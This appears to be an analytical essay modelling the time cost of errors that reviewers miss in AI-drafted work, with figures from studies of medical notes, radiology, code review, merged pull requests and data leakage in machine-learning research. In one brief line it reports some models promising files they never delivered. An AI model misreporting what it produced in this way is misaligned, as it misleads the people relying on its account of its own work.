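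Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Fluent language may make people more willing to accept wrong advice, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

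Tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the draft. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a function that averages a shop's daily sales, and the code counts days with missing data as days with zero sales. If the same model writes the tests, one of them may check for that result, and the faulty code will pass.

Security faults are easy to miss because the program works for ordinary users. For example, a user who has permission won't notice that a permission check is missing. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, concludes that AI assistants produce "functionally plausible but security-incomplete code" unless developers tell them otherwise.

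An error that stops a program usually does less damage than one that leaves it running with wrong results. A crash comes with an error message, and nobody can use the output until someone fixes it. But a faulty sales average looks like any other number, so a shop relying on it might order too little stock for weeks. Correcting the function may take five minutes, but the shop can't undo the orders it has already placed.

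### Adding missed errors to the formula

Let m be the share of bad drafts that reviewers miss, and L the time that each miss costs later, counting everybody's time. The expected time for a task is then

M + R + (1 − w)[(1 − m)H + mL].

With GDPval's averages and GPT-5's 39% success rate, drafts save 44 minutes per task if reviewers miss nothing. If reviewers miss 10% of the bad drafts, the saving disappears once the time lost to each missed draft exceeds about 19 hours, or 2.8 times the time needed to do the task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues measured neither the miss rate nor the time lost, so these values are only illustrations.

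In general, the saving disappears when L reaches

H + S/[(1 − w)m],

where S is the saving with no missed errors. The table gives this limit as a multiple of H. The GPT-5.5 column uses its 84.9% rate, which includes ties with the human expert.

| Share of bad drafts missed | Limit for L with GPT-5 | Limit for L with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 × H | 76 × H |
| 10% | 2.8 × H | 39 × H |
| 20% | 1.9 × H | 20 × H |
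| 50% | 1.4 × H | 8.5 × H |

A better model's mistakes can be much more expensive before it stops being worth using, because it fails less often and saves more time when it succeeds. Its remaining faults may be harder to notice, but even if reviewers missed half of GPT-5.5's failures, each missed failure would have to cost more than eight times as much as the original task before using the model cost more than writing from scratch.

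The limit is always above H because a missed error saves time at first. An expert who notices a bad draft spends 404 minutes redoing the task, while one who doesn't notice finishes sooner. If a study of GPT-5 stopped timing when the expert finished, and experts missed 10% of the model's bad drafts, the measured average saving would be 69 minutes instead of 44.

### How many errors do reviewers miss?

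Some evidence from medicine is close to the 10% in the example. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, and human review added no new errors, about one in eight of the notes that had such an error still had one afterwards. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, as they are in code.

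Reviewers do much worse in experiments that plant wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
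|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The judgement was difficult, though, and they would probably have got some of those ratings wrong without any suggestion.

AI advice that is only sometimes wrong can also lose much of its value. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

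The students accepted about half of the flawed suggestions on their research proposals, and nearly all the audio describers left the wrong folding angle in place. Estimates of m, the share of errors that reviewers miss, range from about one in eight to more than nine in ten, depending on the error and the reviewer.

Planted errors are probably harder to notice than typical ones. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to human experts on GDPval mainly because of formatting errors. Some other models promised files that they never delivered, which any reviewer would notice.

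#### Programmers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They took about 50 minutes per example and could run it, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote short reviews. They also point to reviewers not knowing particular libraries and to some bugs being difficult.

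The contractors were asked to plant bugs that an AI reviewer missed at least once in three attempts, so the test was deliberately hard. But the AI reviewers also found hundreds of errors in real ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code makes them spend longer on it, but may not help them find more faults. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it had the label, yet their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't count the faults that reviewers found, so the experiment shows that a label can raise R but not whether it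 lowers m.

Developers often don't recognize security faults even when they expect someone to look for them. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers wrote code with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate its security. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way, and many didn't realize theirs was insecure.

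In a survey for *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of respondents said they had seen insecure suggestions from AI tools that propose a programmer's next edit. Recognizing these suggestions seemed to take security knowledge as well as practical experience.

### Do errors cost more to fix later?

Many programmers believe that an error takes far more work to fix if it goes unnoticed for a long time. The usual explanation is that other work comes to depend on it. One wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

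The evidence that defects are much harder to fix when found late is weaker than the belief's popularity suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation they found to a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, and related work. Experts from Toshiba and IBM had reported that late defects in large projects took 137 and 117 times as much to fix as early ones, but did not publish their data. NASA's Johnson Space Center found that some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and only 1.5 hours late in it.

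Menzies and colleagues analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to resolve issues later in a project. All the projects used the same development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers. The team argues that the method mostly improves record-keeping and couldn't have eliminated a large effect, but the result may not apply to less disciplined projects.

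These ratios compare late repairs with early ones, but the limit for L compares late repair time with H, the time for the whole task. Suppose a fault would take one hour to fix during a 6.7-hour task. If fixing it later took 137 times as long, L would be about 20 times H. At NASA's ratio, the later fix would take an hour and a quarter, less than a fifth of H. With a 10% miss rate, using GPT-5 drafts would lose time in the first case but still save time in the second.

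L also includes the error's consequences, not only the repair. If a wrong sales figure leads a shop to order too little stock, the time needed to correct the function is a poor measure of the error's cost.

### What happens to AI code after merging?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests that popular open-source projects merged in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of those from AI agents needed another pull request to fix them, compared with 2.34% of those from people. In projects with both kinds, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

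The absolute difference is small, at about one extra fix for every 75 merged pull requests. If each extra fix took ten hours, the extra fixes would add an average of eight minutes per merged pull request. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, so people may not have spent all of that time. But the study counts only faults fixed within a month.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Developers and agents changed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but corrected them at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%). By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human lines. People made more than half of the bug fixes to AI code. Automated scans found 51% more high-severity security weaknesses per line in the AI code.

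Projects that merged more changes without review did more maintenance on AI code relative to human code, about 6% more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed changes. These projects may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that review would have prevented the extra work.

The finding about corrections may depend on how researchers decide why someone changed a line. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the designs of five earlier studies to one dataset of 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear difference in how soon AI and human code changed within the same project. But their result about corrections varied with how they classified the changes. Labels from language models matched human labels about as closely as two people's labels matched each other, while labels from keyword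 rules matched much less closely.

Xia and Miller labeled changes with rules first and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels closely matched one author's in a check of 100 changes, so they aren't obviously wrong. This problem is less likely to affect the study of follow-up fixes, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had people or a validated language model examine every candidate fix.

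None of these studies measured how long the fixes took, so they are better evidence that AI code contains more late faults than of how much work those faults cause. Merging isn't a reliable sign of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that they introduced new problems, some severe, and that larger changes introduced more.

### A data leak found after a month

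Suppose a researcher is training a model to predict machine failures from sensor readings. She first normalizes the readings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. She should calculate both numbers from the training data alone, because the test data stand in for machines the model has never seen. The AI draft calculates them from the training and test data together, so information about the test data leaks into training.

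Suppose the training readings average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and an equal number of test readings from another factory average 14, with the same spread. If she normalizes correctly, using only the training readings' average and standard deviation, the two averages become 0 and 2. The draft instead uses the combined readings, which average 12 with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the two averages end up only 1.4 apart. This makes the test data look more like the training data than readings from a new factory would, and the model may score better in testing than in use.

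Nothing crashes, and the good score gives her no reason to look for a fault. An automatic test might even pass the faulty code and fail the correct code, if it checked that all the normalized readings together averaged zero.

A month later, a colleague tries the model at a third factory and it does badly. After tracing the problem to the normalization, the researcher has to redo:

- the normalization, separately for each way she split the data;
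- every model she trained on the leaked data, including the simple ones she used for comparison;
- the experiments that led her to choose particular sensors and settings;
- promising ideas that she dropped because they scored badly;
- the final test, on new data if earlier test scores had influenced her choices;
- the tables, figures and conclusions based on any of these.

She can keep the raw readings, the failure records and most of the training code.

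Suppose the script would have taken four hours to write by hand and the draft saved three. Finding the leak takes five hours, redoing each of 30 experiments takes an hour of her time, and revising the analysis and paper takes 25 hours. L is then 60 hours, or 15 times H. If every draft like this saves three hours, using them saves time overall only when fewer than one in 20 contains such a leak.

If she had found the leak after the first experiment, L would have been about six hours. Correcting the script takes a few minutes in either case. So late errors can waste a lot of time even if Menzies and colleagues are right that the repair itself doesn't get harder, because the time lost depends on how much work people have built on the error.

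She may be able to save work by first rerunning only the best model and the simplest one. If their scores barely change, most of her choices were probably sound, though she would still need correct numbers for the paper. Normalization leaks often have little effect when the training and test data are very similar.

Leakage is well documented in published research. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that claimed complex models were much better than older methods at predicting civil wars. One study had filled in missing values using training and test data together, and later studies reused its dataset. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression,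 a decades-old statistical method.

### Who pays for missed errors?

A trial that ended when the researcher accepted the script would count the three hours she saved but not the 60 she lost. METR's trial would also have missed a fault that surfaced a month after the change was ready to merge. Xia and Miller cite a study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but the code became more complex and produced more warnings, which eventually slowed the projects down. A study that covered only the first few months could have found only the speedup.

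The person who accepts a draft often isn't the one harmed when its errors surface late. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this problem will grow. AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking it takes human time and experience, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens as a result. Firms gain by using unchecked output because they keep the benefits while others bear part of the risk, and errors build up as hidden debt.

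GDPval's numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose review misses 10% of GPT-5's bad drafts, each missed error costs four times H, and the expert who accepted the draft bears a quarter of that cost.

| Policy | Expert's own time | Everyone's time |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 404 min | 404 min |
| Ask for a draft and review it | 360 min | 434 min |
| Ask for a draft and use it unread | 251 min | 990 min |

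The expert saves himself the most time by not reading the draft, but that is by far the worst choice for the group as a whole. If he had to bear all the consequences himself, he would work alone. Huang and colleagues' model of over-delegation is based on the same conflict of interest.

Catalini and colleagues also worry that fewer people will be able to verify work, because beginners become experts partly by doing routine tasks that AI is taking over. They recommend making firms liable for the harm caused by unchecked output, which would move part of L back to the people who decide whether to check.

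The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much hidden debt exists. It is also weaker where automatic checks work well, as they did in the Bun translation. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. McAleese and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since their AI reviewers started from the same underlying model as ChatGPT and still found more planted bugs than people did. But people had planted those bugs, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own misunderstandings. The AI reviewers also reported bugs that didn't exist, which take time to rule out.

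### People make late errors too

Nearly all the data leaks that Kapoor and Narayanan collected date from before researchers used AI drafts. People working alone also make errors that surface late, so an AI draft should be judged only by the difference between late errors with it and without it.

Suppose an expert's own work has a probability e of containing a late error that takes time L to deal with. Working alone then takes H + eL on average, and the tasks he redoes after rejecting a draft carry the same risk. With GPT-5 and a 10% miss rate, raising e from zero to 5% raises the limit for L from 2.8 to 4.4 times H. If e is above about 13.5%, late errors are a reason to use the drafts, however large L is. This assumes that the drafts counted as successes contain no late errors, which is probably too generous.

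The studies of merged code also include human work for comparison. If agents' pull requests had needed fixes only as often as people's, they would still have needed nearly two-thirds as many fixes as they did. In the security experiment, developers without Copilot didn't write fully secure code either. However, *From Preventive to Reactive* cites an earlier study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

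The difference may also be larger than the studies of merged code suggest. Xia and Miller point out that some code they counted as human was probably written with AI help that the project's records don't show.
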